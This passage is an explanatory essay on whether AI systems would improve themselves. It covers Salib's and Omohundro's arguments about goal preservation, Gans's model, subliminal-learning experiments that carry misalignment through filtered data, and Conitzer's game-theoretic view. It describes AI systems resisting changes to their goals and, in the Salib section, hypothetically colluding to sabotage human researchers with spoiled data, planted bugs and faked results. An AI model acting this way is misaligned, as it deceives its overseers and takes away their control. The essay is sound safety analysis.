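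Suppose he makes a million edits, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious fault that he doesn't notice. If the chances are independent, all the edits succeed with a probability of

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

So he is more likely than not to end up with at least one such fault, even though he was almost certain about each edit. To have a 99% chance of avoiding all such faults, he needs a risk of about one in 100 million per edit.

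Tests can hardly show that a fault occurs in fewer than one in 100 million situations. To be 95% sure that the rate is below one in n, a tester needs about 3n trials without a failure, which here means 300 million trials. At one second each, they would take a single computer about nine and a half years, and every edit would require a new set.

If the surgeon relies on proofs to check his edits, a 1% doubt about whether his proof method is sound applies to all million edits together and doesn't grow with each one. But the proofs cover only what he managed to state, and "my values stay the same" is hard to state for a human brain and no easier for a neural network.

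The calculation also assumes that faults are permanent and that he needs a million edits, but neither has to be true. A later check might catch a fault while he still has a backup from before it. He could also make a hundred larger changes, each with a one in 10,000 risk of failure, and have a 99% chance that all of them succeed. Training is more like this, because a developer tests the model after a large number of small adjustments to its weights instead of approving each of the millions individually. The thought experiment is a strong argument against a system that continuously approves its own changes while nobody checks their combined effect. It is a much weaker argument against occasional changes with thorough tests in between.

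### Would an AI system want to improve itself?

A system that can't be sure a changed version will keep its goals may prefer not to change. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that this is likely. He accepts the usual reasons for thinking a highly capable AI could endanger people: almost any goal is compatible with high ability, resources and self-preservation help with most goals, and aligning an AI (giving it the intended goals) is hard. He then applies these reasons to an AI system considering a more capable successor. He uses words such as "fear" only as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

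The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself, because an improvement helps it pursue that goal for the rest of its existence. A chess program would win more games by calculating faster, and a factory controller would increase output by planning better. He thought this would be difficult to prevent by locking a system out of its own code, since it could try to build an improved agent elsewhere.

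But Omohundro also argued that systems would protect their goals. He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to change it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent would resist, because its future self would destroy what it values now. Salib and Omohundro therefore agree that a goal-directed system would want more ability with the same goals, but they differ on whether it could expect to get both.

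Salib thinks a system often couldn't check that a changed version is better and keeps its goals, because trained systems tend to learn goals that were only correlated with reward during training. He cites an AI rewarded for opening chests in a simulated world. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. When experimenters put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

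In his main example, an AI trained to make paper clips has learned to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is quicker and comes to value casting. The successor is better if judged by the number of paper clips it makes. But the first AI values bending metal rather than paper clips, so from its point of view the successor is a powerful competitor for metal.

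This shows that a successor can be dangerous to its maker, but the maker might still build it. Suppose the present system expects to achieve 100 units of its goal, a successor with the same goal would achieve 1,000, and one with a different goal would achieve none. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance that it keeps the goal is above 10%.

A patient system would still have reason to wait. If it could study the problem until it was 95% sure, it could expect 950 units, compared with 500 from going ahead at 50%. But if there is a 90% chance that its developers will replace it in the meantime, it can expect only 95 units from waiting, so going ahead looks better. Salib's argument is thus strongest for systems that have plenty of time, but newer models usually replace present ones after a year or two.

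The argument also depends on the order in which three abilities appear. Salib rates the danger to people of each possible order.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the system does | Danger before allowing for likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Improve itself, see the risk, align a successor | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate |
| Improve itself, align a successor, see the risk | Improves as far as possible | High |
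| See the risk, improve itself, align a successor | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| See the risk, align a successor, improve itself | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align a successor, see the risk, improve itself | Improves as far as possible once able | High |
| Align a successor, improve itself, see the risk | Improves as far as possible once able | High |

He thinks the order in the third row is by far the most likely. Most people can understand the risk, only a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment turned out to be the easiest of the three, that would be good news, because people would probably solve it soon too. He predicts that progress would level off at around human ability, at least if the AI systems could influence it.

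An AI system can explain a risk without acting on it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one. Claude can presumably explain this too, yet it does a large share of the work on later Claude models when Anthropic's staff ask it to. This doesn't refute Salib, whose argument is about systems that pursue their own goals and decide for themselves whether to improve. But it does mean that successors can be built without any AI system having that as a goal.

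A system also couldn't rely on its own refusal if others went ahead. Salib thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because they could show one another their code or predict an exact copy by considering what they would do themselves, and because there would be very few of them at first. He adds that they might hold back human researchers by spoiling data, planting bugs or faking results that lead nowhere. He presents this as a way people might escape superintelligent AI, but it would require AI systems to deceive and sabotage the people in charge of them, which is one of the dangers alignment research is meant to prevent.

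### Gans's model

The economist Joshua Gans made a related argument with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). The model is a "jungle" economy in which agents don't trade, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. A paper-clip AI starts with no strength. Gans assumes it can improve only by switching on other AIs that specialize in particular tasks, and that it needs a specialist in gaining power to become powerful.

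The model gives the paper-clip AI these choices:

- It can switch on an AI that researches better ways to make paper clips. That AI has no power to seize anything, so the paper-clip AI can withhold resources from it and stay in control.
- It can switch on an AI that accumulates power. That AI will become stronger than its maker, take its resources and spend them on more power, which leaves no paper clips.

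The paper-clip AI therefore uses researchers but does not switch on the power-seeker. Gans's conclusion is narrower than Salib's, because Gans's AI does improve itself, though not in the way that most threatens people.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the power-seeker valued paper clips even slightly more than power for its own sake, its maker might gain by switching it on. Gans considers giving it the goal of handing resources to its maker, but replies that it could never be certain it had gathered enough power, so it would keep gathering more. He also leaves open the case of an "integrated" AI that can change itself and still hold itself to its original goals, where, he writes, the danger to people returns. Salib calls Gans's assumptions contestable and tries to do without them.

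### Does editing oneself avoid the problem?

An obvious objection to both is that a system could edit itself instead of creating a second agent that might compete with it.

Salib answers that the goals' survival matters, not whether the result counts as the same individual. If the AI that values bending metal retrains itself and comes to value casting it, the metal will be cast whether or not the retrained AI is the same individual. Keeping exactly the same reward doesn't help, since the AI's learned goals may differ from that reward and are hard to locate in the weights.

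Backups offer limited protection, because a version whose goals have shifted has no reason to restore its old goals. The hospital agent that now aims to fill the appointment book wouldn't reload the version that aimed to keep waits short. The old version, or a person, has to keep control over which version runs until the tests are over.

Exact copies have the same goals as the original, but Salib thinks even they could become rivals. If an AI's goal is "maximize the metal that I bend", each copy's goal is to bend the metal itself. More computing power is safer, though he suggests that running far faster might change what a system finds worth doing. A person who thought a thousand times faster, for example, would find ordinary conversation unbearably slow.

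These answers work better for retraining than for other changes. A system can add a calculator, a search tool or a better store of notes without changing its weights. It can also run short-lived copies that stop when their task is done, or train narrow models that do one job and have no long-term aims. These changes all carry some risk, but a cautious system could make many of them before it had to solve alignment. Salib could fairly reply that they bring smaller gains in ability. They might still take a system well past human level in fields such as programming.

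### What passes from a model to its successor

In Salib's example, goals fail to carry over, but experiments show that traits can also carry over unintentionally. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they call subliminal learning. They instructed a model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Lists from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

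Harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of a set of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student began as different models. This suggests that the lists don't contain a hidden message about owls that any reader could pick up. A simple network shows how it can work. Suppose a model multiplies a list of inputs x by a list of weights w and adds up the results, written w · x. The teacher has the same weights plus a small change d, which is what makes it favour owls. Training the student to match the teacher's output for x changes the student's weights by

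c × (d · x) × x

where c is a small positive number. To see how far this moves the student in the direction of d, we multiply it by d and get

c × (d · x)²

A square is never negative, so each step moves the student towards the teacher's change, or at worst neither towards it nor away from it, even if x has nothing to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks in general, provided the student has the same starting weights as the teacher and takes a single small training step.

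Follow-up studies looked for the cause in real language models. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some words and numbers are "entangled", so that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers. Later that year, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect didn't require entanglement. Most of it came from a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect.

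Inspecting the training material therefore isn't enough when a system retrains itself on its own filtered answers. The material can look harmless to every reader and still pass on a fault, so someone has to test the retrained model. The effect is also an unreliable way to preserve goals, because it passes on whatever distinguishes the teacher, wanted or not, and largely fails when the successor starts from different random weights, as a model trained from scratch usually does.

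### Conitzer on predicting the outcome

Even if a system could check its next version, people would still have to ask where a long series of versions would lead. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that researchers don't yet have a clear framework for answering that question. In October 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer attended an event organized by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. The group's suggestions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to making sure that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

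Conitzer thinks the list was so varied because people were imagining different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, which hacks computers and proves theorems but stays mostly in the digital world. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots for purposes people can still follow. The most extreme possibility is AI that understands the world in terms people can't grasp. Asking for our approval would then be like asking a dog, which can tell us something useful about dinner, whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

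If that happened, a rule that people must approve each new version would offer little protection. Conitzer doubts that people would resist a computer's judgment even in easier cases. A judge may hesitate to grant bail when a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and an AI's case for a still more capable AI would be much harder to question. He also doesn't think people can hand the whole problem to AI systems that do alignment research. Building the last of those systems would itself be alignment work, and people would have to get it right without knowing which outcome they were preparing for.

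He also models the choice as a game between two parties, such as companies or countries. Each gains 1 from starting the process, and each process does expected damage r to both parties. If the damage adds up, the best choice depends on r:

| Expected damage r | What each party does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Starts | Both are better off than if neither had started |
| Between ½ and 1 | Starts | Both are worse off than if neither had started |
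| Above 1 | Doesn't start | Neither suffers any damage |

The middle row is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The outcome changes if the damage doesn't add up, for example because a single disaster would destroy everything. With r above 1, neither party would start alone. But if one expects the other to start, it may as well start too, since the damage will happen anyway.

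Conitzer compares this with two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and one lit candle could burn the house down. Neither would light one if they lived there alone, but each may do so if the other is going to anyway. He thinks they ought to be able to agree not to light any. He also worries that the comparison makes the danger sound better understood than it is, because the neighbours at least know what a fire would do.
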